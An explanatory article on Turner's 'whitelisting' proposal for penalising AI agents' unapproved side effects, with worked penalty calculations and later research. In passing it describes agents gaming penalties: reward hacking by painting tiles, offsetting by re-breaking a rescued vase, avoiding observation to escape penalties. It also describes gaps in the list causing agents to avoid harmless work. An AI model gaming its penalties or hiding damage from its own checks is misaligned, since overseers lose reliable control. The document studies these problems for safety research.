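# Whitelisting allowed effects learned from observed benign transitions

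## What the proposal is and where it came from

Whitelisting is a proposal for keeping an artificial agent from causing damage that its task does not require. The agent has a list of changes it may make to objects in the world, called a whitelist (many people now say "allowlist"), and it receives a penalty for any change that is not on the list. The entries come from people's approvals or from recordings of acceptable behaviour. Alex Turner, then a student, described the idea in June 2018 and tested it only in small simulated grid worlds.

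### The vase in the way

Turner started from an example in *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah et al., 2016), a survey of research problems about accidents in machine learning. A designer wants a robot to move a box across a room, and a vase of water stands on the shortest route. If the designer rewards only moving the box, the robot will probably knock the vase over, because doing so doesn't reduce its reward.

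The robot in this example is a reinforcement learning agent, a program that learns by trial which actions bring the most reward. At each time step it receives the state of its environment (here, the positions of robot, box and vase), takes an action, and receives a numerical reward. A policy is a rule for choosing an action in each state, and training searches for the policy with the highest total reward. Designers usually multiply a reward k steps away by γᵏ, where γ is a discount factor between 0 and 1. This alone makes a quick route worth more than a slow one. As Amodei and colleagues observed, a reward that covers one aspect of a large environment implicitly gives no weight to the others, so an agent may cause major disruption for a tiny gain at its task.

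Krakovna (2018), in *AI Safety*, defined a side effect as a disruption of the environment that is unnecessary for the agent's objective. If a robot breaks a vase it could have gone around, the broken vase is a side effect. A robot cooking an omelette has to break eggs, so the broken eggs are not a side effect, even though they can't be mended either. Researchers wanted a general rule that would protect the vase and allow the eggs to be broken, without a designer having to foresee either case. Most attempts were impact measures, which score how much an agent changes the world so that the designer can subtract the score from the reward.

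### Forbidding bad effects, or penalising every effect

The obvious fix, a penalty for breaking a vase, protects only vases. The robot might still short out an electrical socket or damage the walls, and Amodei and colleagues doubted that anyone could identify and penalise every possible disruption. *Avoiding Side Effects in Complex Environments* (2020) likens this difficulty to the frame problem, the old puzzle in artificial intelligence of how to specify compactly what an action changes and what it leaves alone.

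A list of forbidden effects also permits whatever its writer forgot to include. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk, made a related point in Arbital's *Low impact*, an encyclopedia-style article that predates Turner's work. He argued that such a list becomes less reliable as the agent becomes more capable, because the agent can then affect things that nobody thought to list.

A designer might instead penalise any change. The crudest version penalises the distance between the present state and the starting state. Amodei and colleagues called this very naive because the agent would also resist change from other sources, including natural processes and the actions of other agents. A better version compares the present state with the state that would have resulted had the agent done nothing, called the inaction baseline. The agent is then not penalised for changes that would have happened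 anyway. The result still depends heavily on how the designer describes states and measures distance. For example, a spinning fan can be described as a constant environment or a constantly changing one.

Another defect of distances, which mattered a good deal to Turner, is that they are symmetric, so A is as far from B as B is from A. If the agent breaks a vase that would otherwise have stayed whole, the penalty is the distance between a broken vase and a whole one. If the agent lifts a vase off a conveyor belt before it can fall and break, the penalty is the same, because the actual outcome and the baseline have swapped places. Krakovna pointed out that the agent is therefore penalized as much for saving a vase as for breaking one, though breaking it is clearly worse.

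The equal penalty can also lead an agent to undo a rescue. In a simulated grid world built to test for this, Krakovna's team rewarded an agent for taking a vase off a belt and penalised its distance from the default outcome, or baseline. The agent took the vase off, collected the reward, and put the vase back on. *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability* (Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues, 2018) explains that the vase is broken in the baseline, so the agent is penalised for as long as the real vase stays whole, and breaking it ends the penalty. Their revised paper attributes this "offsetting" to the choice of baseline, whereas Krakovna's earlier explanation, which Turner quoted, attributed it to the symmetry of the measure. Yudkowsky had imagined the same behaviour on a larger scale, where an agent told to cure cancer with minimal impact might keep the world's annual death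 statistics unchanged.

### Allowing a few effects

Turner published his answer, *Worrying about the Vase*, on the forum LessWrong on 16 June 2018, under the user name TurnTrout. In it, he proposed to "allow a few effects, and penalize everything else". If the writer of a list of forbidden effects overlooks a harmful one, the agent is free to cause it, whereas if a harmless effect is left off a list of allowed ones, the agent avoids a harmless change or is penalized for making it.

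Computer security has long used the same contrast. A glossary from NIST, the US standards agency, defines whitelisting as a policy of "default deny all or allow by exception", together with a timely process for adding exceptions. An administrator who lists the programs that may run on a computer does not need to know every virus. A commenter on Turner's post drew this parallel and approved of the method as "safe by default".

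Yudkowsky had already considered a similar idea. In Arbital's example of curing cancer, operators might approve the few further consequences they want, such as people noticing that they feel healthier, and have the agent minimise the rest. He also saw that they could not approve everything that follows from a completed task, because if the task is to paint cars pink, the paint might consist of nanomachines that keep replicating. Turner's whitelist entries are smaller than "the consequences of the cure", and three features distinguish them.

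Each whitelist entry is a transition, a change of one object from one class to another, such as vase to shards. The classes are the categories to which the agent's recognition system assigns objects. A distance measure, by contrast, compares whole states of the world. Turner warned readers not to mistake the whitelist for a list of permitted world states or of permitted moves between them. Listing changes to objects leaves far fewer possibilities to cover. A room with ten objects, each either whole or broken, has 1,024 possible states but only twenty possible changes to single objects. If all ten objects are vases, the twenty changes reduce to two, vase to shards and shards to vase.

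The entries are also directed. A list can allow shards to become a vase without allowing a vase to become shards, so it can let an agent mend things and still penalize it for breaking them. In the belt example, an agent that lifts the vase to safety receives no penalty because it has not changed the class of any object.

The system learns the whitelist from examples. A supervisor shows it a few videos of agents making acceptable changes, and it does not penalize any transition that appears in them. Amodei and colleagues had suggested learning an impact penalty across many tasks, reasoning that a painting robot and a cleaning robot should both avoid knocking over furniture. Turner's method needs only recordings of ordinary work, which are easier for a supervisor to collect than examples of damage.

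### The reward with the penalty in it

The whitelist enters the agent's training through the reward. Write s for the state before an action, a for the action, s′ for the state after it, and W for the whitelist. The new reward is

R′(s, a, s′) = R(s, a, s′) − β · P(s, s′; W)

where R is the task reward, P is the penalty for transitions between s and s′ that are not in W, and β is the penalty weight, the number that sets how much a penalised change costs relative to the task. Turner wrote the formula without a separate β, so that any weighting sits inside the penalty. Krakovna and colleagues use the weighted form for impact measures in general, with the deviation from a baseline state in the place of P.

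Suppose the agent earns 10 points for delivering the box and loses 1 point per step. The straight route takes six steps and breaks the vase; the detour takes eight. On the task reward alone, the straight route scores 4 and the detour 2, so the agent breaks the vase. A 5-point penalty for the transition from vase to shards lowers the straight route's score to −1, and the agent takes the detour. With a penalty of only half a point, the straight route still scores higher, 3.5 to 2. The agent's choice therefore depends on the size of the penalty as well as on which transitions are whitelisted.

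The omelette example shows how a whitelist differs from a general measure of change. In the scheme of Krakovna and colleagues, an agent making an omelette is penalized for breaking the eggs but breaks them anyway because the reward for the omelette is larger. The designer therefore relies on the reward and the penalty being in the right proportion. With a whitelist that contains the transition from whole egg to cracked egg, the agent receives no penalty for breaking eggs but the full penalty for breaking a vase.

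The penalty only adjusts the task reward, so an agent with a whitelist and no task reward would have no reason to move the box at all. Turner described an impact measure as an extra precaution added to whatever goal the designer supplies. One commenter asked why anyone would need one in the long run. The commenter argued that tasks such as "make money" or "win this war" unavoidably have many side effects, so an agent needs a detailed model of its user's values to do them safely, and an agent with such a model could avoid bad side effects without an impact measure. Turner agreed that a fully aligned agent, one that works for human values just as people want, needs nothing further. But he thought designers who don't know whether their agent is aligned might want impact measures for the same reason they want an off-switch.

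Subtracting a penalty for departing from something trusted is still common. Cohen, Hutter and colleagues (2025), in *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do*, describe all the leading language models of the time as reinforcement learning agents trained to stay close to a trusted "base policy", a model that only predicts. That penalty applies to the agent's choice of actions, whereas Turner's applies to what happens to the objects around the agent.

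### Origin, claims and doubts

Turner had the core idea within an hour of starting to think about *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*. He developed it for an application to the Center for Human-Compatible AI at the University of California, Berkeley, and then extended it as his final project in Bayesian statistics. Coursework and research on computational molecule design filled his working day, and he thought about whitelisting on walks and in dull classes, for perhaps five to ten hours a week over a few months.

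That summer, Turner won the $2,500 second prize in the third round of the AI Alignment Prize for this post and its sequel, *Overcoming Clinginess in Impact Measures*, which deals with an agent's incentive to stop other people from causing changes. Mowshowitz and Slepnev (2018) ran the prize with money from the researcher Paul Christiano. The round drew 12 entrants, and the $7,500 first prize went to Vanessa Kosoy for a research agenda on learning theory. The judges were especially happy with the amount of good discussion Turner's two posts had generated.

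Turner claimed a lot for the method. He listed the faults of distance-based measures, among them offsetting, equal charges for breaking and fixing, difficulty of computation, and penalties swamped by random events elsewhere in the universe, and wrote that whitelisting had none of them. He also claimed that:

- An incomplete whitelist costs missed opportunities and does not lead to unsafe behaviour.
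- The penalty protects against gaps in the task reward, and it carries over to unfamiliar situations as long as the objects there roughly fit the classes the system knows.
- It blocks some reward hacking, which means collecting reward in a way that defeats its purpose. An agent that must find the shortest path of blue tiles, and has a can of blue paint, could paint red tiles blue. With a whitelist it would pay for each transition from red tile to blue tile.
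- An agent with some foresight will learn to avoid actions that probably lead to unlisted changes, although the method does not make the learning process itself safe.
- People can adjust the list before and after deployment. If one unlisted transition holds up many otherwise rewarding plans, the agent can ask for permission to add it.
- Designers can use the list to shape behaviour that is hard to teach in other ways, such as shooting only ships of certain colours in the game Space Invaders.

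As evidence, he compared two agents in 100 random grid worlds. The agent with a whitelist broke almost nothing, while an ordinary one broke more than 80 vases.

He was "fairly confident" that whitelisting would help with safety in the short and middle term, but sceptical of its "robustness to scale". He took that phrase from the researcher Scott Garrabrant, who used it for whether a proposal still works, or at least fails gracefully, when the system's capabilities change. He wrote that even an idealised whitelist would not be enough to align an otherwise unaligned agent. He still thought it worth having, like a seatbelt in a car, and his intuition in June 2018 was that the idea "almost works in the limit".

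## Describing a change and calculating its penalty

To use the reward R − β · P, a designer needs a way to calculate P from the agent's sensor data. In the method Turner described, a recognition system divides the scene into objects and gives each one a class belief, a set of probabilities for the classes the object might belong to. After the agent acts, the system compares the new class belief for each object with the old one. P then penalizes any probability that moved from one class to another through a transition that is not on the whitelist.

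### Dividing the scene into objects

In Turner's example of a class belief, an object is a chair with probability 0.5, a phone with probability 0.3 and a computer with probability 0.2. Keeping all the probabilities, rather than only the most likely class, prevents small changes in belief from counting as large ones. Suppose the probability that an object is a vase falls from 0.51 to 0.49 while the probability that it is a jug rises from 0.49 to 0.51. The most likely class changes from vase to jug, but only 0.02 of probability has moved.

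The method assumes that the scene splits into discrete objects and that one level of description is enough, so the system should not have to identify a forest, a tree in the forest and the tree's bark all at once. Turner also wondered how to treat a field, the sky or the dark places between the stars, which are hardly objects. Something that isn't an object has no class belief, so the method can't penalise an agent for changing it. It would penalise an agent for filling the sky with smoke only if the smoke then changed things that the system does recognise.

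Turner relied on such indirect penalties, assuming that the classes cover most bad side effects "directly or indirectly". His example was pollution, which may incur no penalty at first but generally leads to several penalised transitions later. How much those later penalties affect the agent's choices depends on its discount factor. At a discount factor of 0.9, a penalty 50 steps away counts for about half a percent of its full size.

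To compare beliefs, the system must also match objects after the action with the same objects before it. In 2018, Turner thought existing methods for outlining and tracking objects would do most of this matching, but he saw a difficulty in telling an object that has left the camera's view from one that no longer exists. An agent might start something, look away while the damage happens, then look back and take what it sees for a new object.

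Trackers make a similar mistake even when the object stays in view. *Tracking and Understanding Object Transformations* (2025) sets the task of following objects while their appearance changes completely, as when a red apple becomes a pile of white pieces. When existing trackers erred, they tended to report the changed object as missing. This error is especially bad for a whitelist. If a vase broke, it would drop out of the record, the shards would enter as new objects with no earlier class, and there would be no pair of beliefs to compare. A designer could add "absent" as a class, so that vase to absent became an unlisted transition, but then the agent would be penalized whenever it looked away from a vase.

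Another difficulty is that Turner's transitions take one object to one class, whereas a broken vase is many objects. His scheme treats the heap of shards as a single object. Newer tracking work records the pieces. In *Tracking Objects Through Assembly and Decomposition* (2026), the output for a video includes every object's track and a set of state changes. Each state change consists of the frame where it happened, the tracks involved before and after it, and a description in words. *Taking Apart and Putting Together* (2026) has an AI agent control an object tracker and log every case of one object becoming several or several becoming one. The agent is told to count any change in what forms a unit, "however small the part involved", but to exclude contact that ends when the hand lets go.

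A whitelist could use such records as entries, for example a change from four legs and a top to a table. The designer would then have to decide whether that entry also covers a table with three legs. Matching is even harder when changes are described in free text. *O-VAD* (2026), a system for spotting faults in industrial video, uses a vision-language model (a model that takes in images and text) to describe each change and its cause this way, with phrases such as "compression deformation" or "material release". The system is therefore not limited to predefined classes, but a whitelist built on its descriptions would need a way to tell when two of them mean the same change.

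### Charging for belief that moves

Turner writes in his post that the penalty is proportional to how much probability "changed hands" among the classes, and he leaves the details to a linked paper and code. The calculation here is reconstructed from his description, so his program may differ in detail.

Take one object, with the belief b(c) that it belongs to class c before the action and b′(c) afterwards. Some classes lose probability and others gain it, and the losses equal the gains because both sets of probabilities add up to 1. The total amount moved is

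m = ½ Σ |b′(c) − b(c)|

where the sum runs over all classes. The half is there because the sum counts each bit of moved probability twice, once where it left and once where it arrived. The object's penalty is the part of m that moved along unlisted transitions, and P adds up these penalties over all objects.

Here is a robot's belief about the vase in its path, before and after it drives straight on:

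| Class | Before | After | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vase | 0.8 | 0.1 | −0.7 |
| Shards | 0.1 | 0.8 | +0.7 |
| Anything else | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0 |

A probability of 0.7 has moved from vase to shards. If that transition is not on the whitelist, P is 0.7 and the agent loses 0.7β. Suppose the detour round the vase reduces its reward by 2 units. The agent goes round once 0.7β exceeds 2, so the penalty weight β must be above about 2.86. If the system had been certain both times, the whole probability of 1 would have moved, and any weight above 2 would have been enough. A designer who assumes perfect recognition may therefore set the weight too low.

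Critics in the comments asked which beliefs the agent compares. One worried that if an agent were already sure what it was about to do, its beliefs would not shift when it acted, so a fully planned breakage would count as no change. Turner answered that the agent compares its beliefs about the actual world at one time step and the next. An agent that knew it would break the vase is therefore still penalized, because the vase was whole at one step and broken at the next.

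The same critic pointed out that a penalty on shifts in belief gives the agent a reason to learn as little as possible. Suppose the agent sees an object across the room that is equally likely to be a vase or a jug, then walks closer and finds that it is a vase. A probability of 0.5 has moved from jug to vase, and the agent incurs a penalty for looking unless that odd transition is on the whitelist. Turner had also noticed this, and considered it part of the more general problem of getting agents to want to know how the world is.

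### Two pairings of the same beliefs

In the vase example, only one class lost probability and only one gained it, so the probability must have moved from the first to the second. The movement is also clear whenever only one class loses probability or only one gains it. When two or more classes lose probability and two or more gain it, the beliefs no longer determine the penalty.

Suppose an object's belief is divided equally between classes A and B before the action, and equally between C and D after it. The whitelist contains only the transitions A to C and B to D. If the system pairs A with C and B with D, all the probability moves along whitelisted transitions and the penalty is 0. If it pairs A with D and B with C, none does and the penalty is 1. If it splits the probability lost by each class evenly between C and D, the penalty is 0.5. All three penalties are consistent with Turner's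 description.

Either pairing could have happened. Suppose a mail-sorting robot can't read whether a letter is for Paris or Rome, and can't see afterwards which tray the letter fell into. Its beliefs before and after sorting are the same whether it always sorts such letters correctly or always incorrectly.

A designer can settle the question by choosing either a lenient or a strict penalty. Let f(c, c′) be the amount that moves from class c to class c′. The amounts leaving each class must add up to its loss, and the amounts reaching each class must add up to its gain. The lenient penalty is the smallest total of f over unlisted transitions that satisfies these constraints, and the strict penalty is the largest. A computer can find either quickly by solving a small linear program. The lenient penalty is zero whenever listed transitions alone could explain the observed losses and gains. The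 strict penalty better suits whitelisting, whose appeal is that it forbids whatever nobody has allowed, but it penalizes the agent for ambiguity it may be unable to avoid.

The problem arises because the system holds a separate belief for each moment, without representing how the moments are connected. It could instead hold a joint belief, which gives a probability to each complete history, such as "a letter for Paris that went into the Rome tray". The penalty would then be the total probability of the unlisted histories. This would also remove the penalty for looking. On walking up to the vase, the agent would conclude that the object is a vase and was one all along, so it would give no probability to the history in which a jug became a vase. Turner's post does not propose this. It would require a model of which changes are likely, while his version needs only a recogniser that runs on each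 frame separately.

### Measuring distance in a latent space

Turner regarded classes as a rough approximation. He wanted to capture which objects may change and in what ways, and named classes are too coarse for that. For example, chipping a vase doesn't change its class. His alternative, latent-space whitelisting, instead represents each object as a point in a latent space, a learned space in which similar objects are meant to lie close together. The whitelist then stores the start and end points of each change in the approved recordings.

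When an object moves from z₁ to z₂, the score is its distance from the nearest approved change:

D(z₁, z₂) = min [ d(z₁, z_start) + d(z₂, z_end) ]

The minimum runs over the whitelisted changes, and d is straight-line distance. The two endpoints must come from the same recorded change. If the agent could combine the start of one change with the end of another, a list containing "egg to omelette" and "clay to vase" would also permit "egg to vase".

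Turner suggested picturing each whitelisted change as a one-way wormhole. An object that starts near the entrance and ends near the exit incurs almost no penalty. A change that resembles a whitelisted one is therefore still penalized, but less than an unfamiliar one.

Suppose the whitelist contains a single change, from (0, 0) to (3, 4), two points that are 5 apart. An object that moves from (0, 1) to (3, 4) starts 1 away from the approved start and finishes at the approved end, so its penalty is 1, which seems reasonable. An object that stays at (0, 0) is at the approved start but 5 away from the approved end, so its penalty is 5. The agent is therefore penalized for leaving the object alone and can avoid the penalty by making the whitelisted change. This comes close to requiring a change that the whitelist was only meant to permit, even though Turner had said just before giving the formula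 that any movement in the latent space is undesirable to begin with.

He may have meant the formula only for objects that move. That would not help much, because an object that shifts from (0, 0) to (0, 0.1) still scores about 4.9.

The following repair is new analysis and does not come from Turner's post or the comments on it. Let the penalty be the smaller of D and the direct distance the object moved, d(z₁, z₂). For the same one-entry list this gives:

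| Change | Turner's score | Direct distance | Smaller of the two |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) to (3, 4), the approved change | 0 | 5 | 0 |
| (0, 1) to (3, 4) | 1 | 4.2 | 1 |
| Stays at (0, 0) | 5 | 0 | 0 |
| (0, 0) to (0, 0.1) | 4.9 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| (3, 4) to (0, 0), the reverse | 10 | 5 | 5 |

Objects that stay put now get no penalty, and small wobbles get a small one. The penalty still depends on the direction of the change, since the approved change gets 0 and its reverse gets 5. In Turner's picture, his formula forces every object through a wormhole, and the repair lets it travel directly when that is shorter. Equivalently, the repair adds "no change" to the whitelist for every point in the space. By the triangle inequality, the smallest penalty these entries can give is d(z₁, z₂), which comes from the entry at the object's own starting point.

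The repair does not improve the quality of the space. Turner thought it reasonable that nearby points would correspond to similar objects, but he wrote that this needed further investigation. If a porcelain bowl lay near an egg, and its fragments near a cracked egg, a whitelist made for cooking would reduce the agent's penalty for smashing bowls. The scores also have no natural unit. The probability moved for a single object is at most 1, but a latent distance can be any size, so a designer who retrains the space has to choose the penalty weight again.

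### What current object-based models provide

Turner had no latent space of objects to test this on, and his experiments used classes. Researchers have since built many such spaces. A world model is a learned model that predicts how an environment will change, often in response to an agent's actions, and an object-centric one predicts object by object. *Object-Centric World Models for Causality-Aware Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes the usual approach, in which a network learns without labels to divide an image into "slots", each holding the latent description of one object. These descriptions are roughly the points that latent-space whitelisting requires.

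Distances between object representations may not measure what a whitelist needs. In *When Object-Centric World Models Meet Policy Learning*, Ferraro, Nakano and colleagues (2025) built a model that stores each object's position, depth, scale, transparency and appearance as separate numbers. They trained it on a simulated robot arm lifting blocks and examined 39 moments of contact in ten test runs. The numbers for an object's position, scale and appearance began to shift as the arm came near, up to about ten frames before contact, although they should change only once the arm touches the object.

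An agent with a latent-distance penalty would be penalized for those shifts, so it would have a reason to keep its arm away from all objects, including those its task required it to pick up. Ferraro and colleagues suggest giving the agent a moving average of each object's description, which would smooth out brief disturbances. A penalty calculated from this average would also be steadier, but it would respond more slowly to a real breakage.

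Turner's proposal could use their design's separation of position and appearance. A designer could then set different penalties for changes to each, allowing the agent to move a vase freely while penalising it heavily for altering the vase's appearance.

In *Better Slots, Better Worlds*, Nazirjonov, Prasanna and colleagues (2026) tested how much clean separation of objects matters for planning. Their main task, PushT, involves pushing a T-shaped block on a flat surface. They varied only the encoder, the part of the system that turns images into slots. Success at the task correlated strongly (0.96) with how well the slots separated the objects, until the separation was good and the gains levelled off. An older encoder that split single objects across several slots and mixed them with the background reached 74.7% success, compared with 84.7% for a cleaner one.

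A more worrying result for whitelisting came when the researchers gave the poor encoder readings of the robot's own position and an extra training objective. Success rose to 85.3%, level with the clean encoder, though the poor encoder's slots still failed to isolate the objects. An agent can therefore do its job well while its record of objects is badly wrong, so good task performance is no evidence that its whitelist penalties refer to real things. Every model they tested also failed when the objects changed shape, since a new shape alters how things behave on contact. An agent has to predict breakages to plan around them, and its predictions would be least reliable for unfamiliar shapes.

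### Changes that leave the class as it was

Better recognition would not help with changes that leave an object's class the same. Turner gives the example of an agent that passes powerful magnets over a hard drive. This erases the data, but the object is still classed as a hard drive, so the penalty is zero. He called whitelisting "wholly unable" to capture the importance of such informational states, and he did not see how to represent them sensibly even in a latent space. A designer could split the class into "drive with data" and "blank drive", but the system would have to read the drive to tell which it was, because the two look the same to a camera.

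*Epistemic Side Effects & Avoiding Them (Sometimes)* (Klassen et al., 2022) introduces the idea of unintended changes to what agents know or believe, and describes how a reinforcement learning agent can avoid some harmful ones. If a robot moves a set of keys while tidying, the keys are still keys, but their owner now has a false belief about where they are.

The keys are also an example of displacement, which Turner had not considered at first. A commenter observed that people drop or throw things where nobody can get them back, and suggested grading objects by how freely the agent may treat them, from untouchable to entirely unrestricted. The agent could handle a book, for example, as long as it stayed legible and within reach. Turner replied that "out of reach" depends on whose reach one means, and that it wasn't clear whether or how whitelisting should penalise displacement. He expected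 the worst cases to show up as changes of class anyway, as would certainly happen if an agent put people into space without protection.

He conceded that objects misplaced but not damaged were a valid concern. He tentatively suggested leaving them to the task reward, arguing that an agent that ignored everything people care about would be a bigger problem than misplaced objects. He did not want to write rules for each object's function because he thought a solution with more parts was less likely to work. This leaves a fairly large gap in practice, since a household robot would move far more things than it would break.

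### Describing a state by its facts

Automated planning, the branch of artificial intelligence that works out sequences of actions in advance, describes states in a way that makes displacement easy to detect. *Planning to Avoid Side Effects* (Klassen, McIlraith and colleagues, 2022) uses the STRIPS notation, in which a state is the list of facts that are true in it. Each action is defined by the facts it requires, the facts it adds and the facts it deletes, and all other facts stay as they were. Planning researchers call a fact that can change a fluent, and the paper defines a fluent side effect as a fact that becomes true or false although the goal did not require it. The simplest cautious planner picks a plan with as few of these side effects as possible.

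Suppose the initial facts are "box at A", "vase on table" and "vase whole", and the goal is "box at B". The straight route knocks the vase to the floor and makes all three facts false. The detour makes only "box at A" false. This strictly counts as a side effect because the goal mentions only B, but every successful plan has it, so it doesn't affect the choice and the planner takes the detour. The definition would also count moving the vase, unbroken, to a high shelf as a side effect, while Turner's class-based method would give that move no penalty.

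A disadvantage of the plain count is that it treats a moved vase and a broken one alike. Klassen and colleagues say it isn't designed to identify harmful changes, and they suggest giving some facts more weight than others. They add that their measure of distance between states need not be symmetric, so a designer could penalize "vase whole" becoming false but not becoming true. If every approved change had a weight of zero and every other change had a positive weight, their planner would be using a whitelist of facts.

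They also offer a more discriminating test, which suits displaced objects. A plan has a goal side effect on another agent if that agent could have reached some goal before the plan was carried out but can't afterwards. For example, a robot that finishes its job still holding a screwdriver prevents others from doing any task that needs it, but they can still do those tasks if the robot puts the screwdriver down a little further along the bench.

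In one of their simulated worlds, a robot truck drives to a factory and leaks oil on every square it touches, and a beaver and a raccoon can't enter oily squares. The direct route puts all three of the animals' possible goals out of reach. A plan in which the truck cleans up some squares on the way blocks only one. Counting the goals the animals can no longer reach answers Turner's question about whose reach is meant, but the planner needs a list of the other agents' possible goals and actions. In these examples the researchers wrote the goals by hand.

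Zhang, Durfee and Singh (2018) also use a list of permitted changes. Their method describes a state by its feature values and asks the user which features are safe to change. When a commenter asked Turner how his method compared, he replied that features are hard to define outside toy worlds. For example, an agent that may open an interior door has to determine whether a door that is unlocked but closed, or slightly ajar, counts as open. Turner's class beliefs handle this a little better because they can represent a door that is ajar as 0.6 open and 0.4 closed.

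Lists of facts have the same main limitation as lists of classes, in that a system can't penalise a change it can't express. Klassen, McIlraith and Muise (2022), in *An AI Safety Threat from Learned Planning Models*, explain that this mattered less when people wrote planning models by hand, because the person who wrote the model usually wrote the goal too, and the model contained little that the goal did not mention. A model learned from data may have a much larger vocabulary, so it can express side effects that its users never thought of, such as broken vases. But the users may not know all of its terms or what they refer to, for instance how small an object has to be for the predicate "small" to apply.

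### When the floor becomes tiles

All these calculations assume a fixed list of classes. Turner named this assumption and described how it could fail. Suppose the whitelist leaves out the transition from floor to tiles, so an agent is penalized for breaking up a tiled floor. Later the agent learns more and comes to see the floor as several dozen separate tiles. If it then pulls one up, the tile has moved but its class hasn't changed. The penalty doesn't cover displacement, so the agent receives no penalty, even though the whitelist is the same and the floor is just as damaged.

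Researchers call this an ontological crisis. An agent revises its ontology, the set of objects and classes into which it divides the world, and rules stated in the old terms no longer have a clear meaning. Turner was optimistic at first. It seemed obvious to him that any sound revision should leave the agent's scores for the same worlds unchanged, and he considered writing this up before finding that Yudkowsky had already done so at length. By June 2018, however, he thought it would be tricky to prove that a whitelist keeps its meaning through such revisions, even for someone who knew exactly how the old terms map onto the new ones.

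A designer could try to avoid the crisis by keeping the recogniser that calculates the penalty separate from the agent and never updating it. The recogniser would then still classify the floor as a floor, however the agent came to think of it. But a frozen recogniser can't account for later discoveries, so an agent with a better understanding of the world could cause damage that the recogniser has no class for. Turner was unsure whether a designer would have to specify by hand how the world divides into objects, or where to attach the penalty in an agent that might modify itself.

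Using the agent's own ontology requires finding it, and one commenter did not want to assume that anyone could point to where it was in an AI's architecture. Another hoped for agents whose world models people could translate into familiar terms such as objects and space. That commenter admitted that this moved most of the side-effects problem into the translation problem, but thought it belonged there and that researchers should prioritize it.

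## Building the list from trusted data

Once a designer has chosen a set of object classes, the system needs a list of acceptable transitions between them. There are 2,450 possible transitions among 50 classes, counting each direction separately, and nearly a million among 1,000 classes. Nobody could approve a million transitions one by one, so most of the list has to come from recordings.

### Recordings, demonstrations and approvals

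A cooking video, for example, might supply the transitions from egg to cracked egg and from clean pan to dirty pan. Nobody has to label the changes or know what the cook was trying to make. But the system adds every change it recognises to the list, including those the cook never noticed. If a cat scratches the sofa in the background, the list will also allow the transition from sofa to torn sofa.

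A demonstration is a recording of someone doing a task in order to teach it. It can show what the person avoided as well as what they changed. When a demonstrator carries a box the long way round a vase, the detour suggests that breaking the vase would have been wrong. A whitelist doesn't use this information, because it records only transitions and the vase didn't undergo one.

An explicit approval, where someone considers a named transition and agrees to it, is stronger evidence than a recording. A supervisor who trusted a whole video may never have thought about a particular change in it. Approvals can still be mistaken, because the person approves a description and may picture a different case. Someone who approves "wall to painted wall" is probably thinking of their own wall, not the neighbour's. It would make sense to store each entry's origin, so that a designer can tell which entries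 a person has judged and trace a bad one back to its video.

An entry applies everywhere, whatever its origin. If a renovation video adds the transition "wall to rubble" to the list, the agent is permitted to knock down any wall in any house. The designer could use narrower classes, such as "wall marked for removal", but the list would then need more entries to cover the same work.

A commenter on Turner's post doubted that demonstrations could supply enough entries even for simple permissions. To let an agent paint any tile, the list needs red to blue, blue to red, red to yellow and so on, or 20 entries for five colours. The system could fill in missing entries by generalising, but then an agent that controls traffic lights might infer that it may change green to red because it may change red to green. Turner conceded that the agent might have to do without the missing colours. He added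 that in a latent space, approving one colour change would at least lower the penalty for others.

He also described the whitelist as closed under transitivity, meaning that if A may become B and B may become C, then A may become C. The same commenter replied that this holds only if the agent can pass through B without much difficulty, and pointed out that a designer could have a computer add the combined entries. Adding them is risky because if one video supplies "tree to log" and another supplies "log to ash", the combined entry "tree to ash" lets the agent set fire to a standing tree.

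### Accidents in the recordings

If the recordings include an accident, the whitelist will allow the agent to cause the same kind of damage. Suppose a cup breaks once in every 500 recorded changes, on average. A collection of 200 changes then has a 33% chance of containing at least one broken cup, and a collection of 2,000 has a 98% chance. A single broken cup adds the change from cup to shards to the list, and the agent can then break any number of cups without penalty. So as a designer collects more recordings, the list gains harmful entries along with useful ones. Anyone who can slip a recording into the collection could also add a permission deliberately.

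A transition's absence from the recordings isn't evidence that it is harmful, either. A week of kitchen videos may never show anyone replacing a light bulb, simply because no bulb failed that week. The system then penalises the change from dead bulb to working bulb because it isn't on the whitelist, just as it penalises the change from vase to shards. If a designer used unlisted transitions as examples of damage, say to train a harm detector, the detector would learn that changing a bulb is harmful.

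### Estimating what the list lacks

Gaps in the list make an agent refuse or avoid harmless work, so a designer would like to know how large they are before putting the agent to use. Let n be the number of recorded transitions, counting repeats, and φ₁ the number of types that appear exactly once. The missing mass is the probability that the next benign transition will be of a type absent from the recordings. The Good–Turing estimate of it is

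missing mass ≈ φ₁ / n

Alan Turing devised this kind of estimate while breaking Enigma codes, according to the statistician I. J. Good. *STADS* (2018) applies it to software testing, to estimate how likely the next test is to trigger behaviour not yet seen.

In *Just Wing It*, Pananjady, Muthukumar and Thangaraj (2024) give an intuitive reason why it works. We can remove each recorded transition in turn and check whether its type appears among the others. If it doesn't, that transition would have surprised someone who had only the rest of the data. This happens only for the φ₁ types that appear once, so the surprise rate across all n transitions is φ₁/n.

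If 12 of 200 recorded transitions are of types seen only once, about 6% of future benign transitions will be of new types. The probability that a task with 40 independent changes involves only types on the list is 0.94⁴⁰, or about 8%, so about 92% of such tasks will include at least one change whose type is not on the list. For tasks with five changes, the figure is 27%.

*Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (2023) gives an error bound for estimates like the 6%, which holds for any distribution of types if the samples are independent. With 200 samples and 95% confidence, the bound is 44 percentage points either way, which is too wide to be useful. The typical error is much smaller. A count of 12 tends to vary by three or four between sets of recordings, which would move the estimate to about 4% or 8%. The 40-change task would then meet a gap 80% or 96% of the time, so the practical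 conclusion is the same.

The larger uncertainty comes from the formula's assumption that the recorded transitions are independent of one another. Transitions in videos usually aren't. A cook who cracks one egg tends to crack several, so egg to cracked egg appears many times in a single video and doesn't count as a type seen once, even if no other video contains an egg. Pananjady and colleagues give an example in which a sequence mostly repeats its last item and only occasionally draws a new one from a very large set. Unseen items hold at least three quarters of the probability, but the Good–Turing estimate is at most one quarter on average, and collecting more data need not close the gap.

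Their correction counts a transition as a surprise if its type never appears outside a window around it. Suppose the 200 transitions come from 20 videos of ten transitions each. Besides the 12 types seen once, four types appear five times each, with all five appearances in the same video. If the window is as long as a video, there are 12 + 20 = 32 surprises, and the estimate rises from 6% to 16%.

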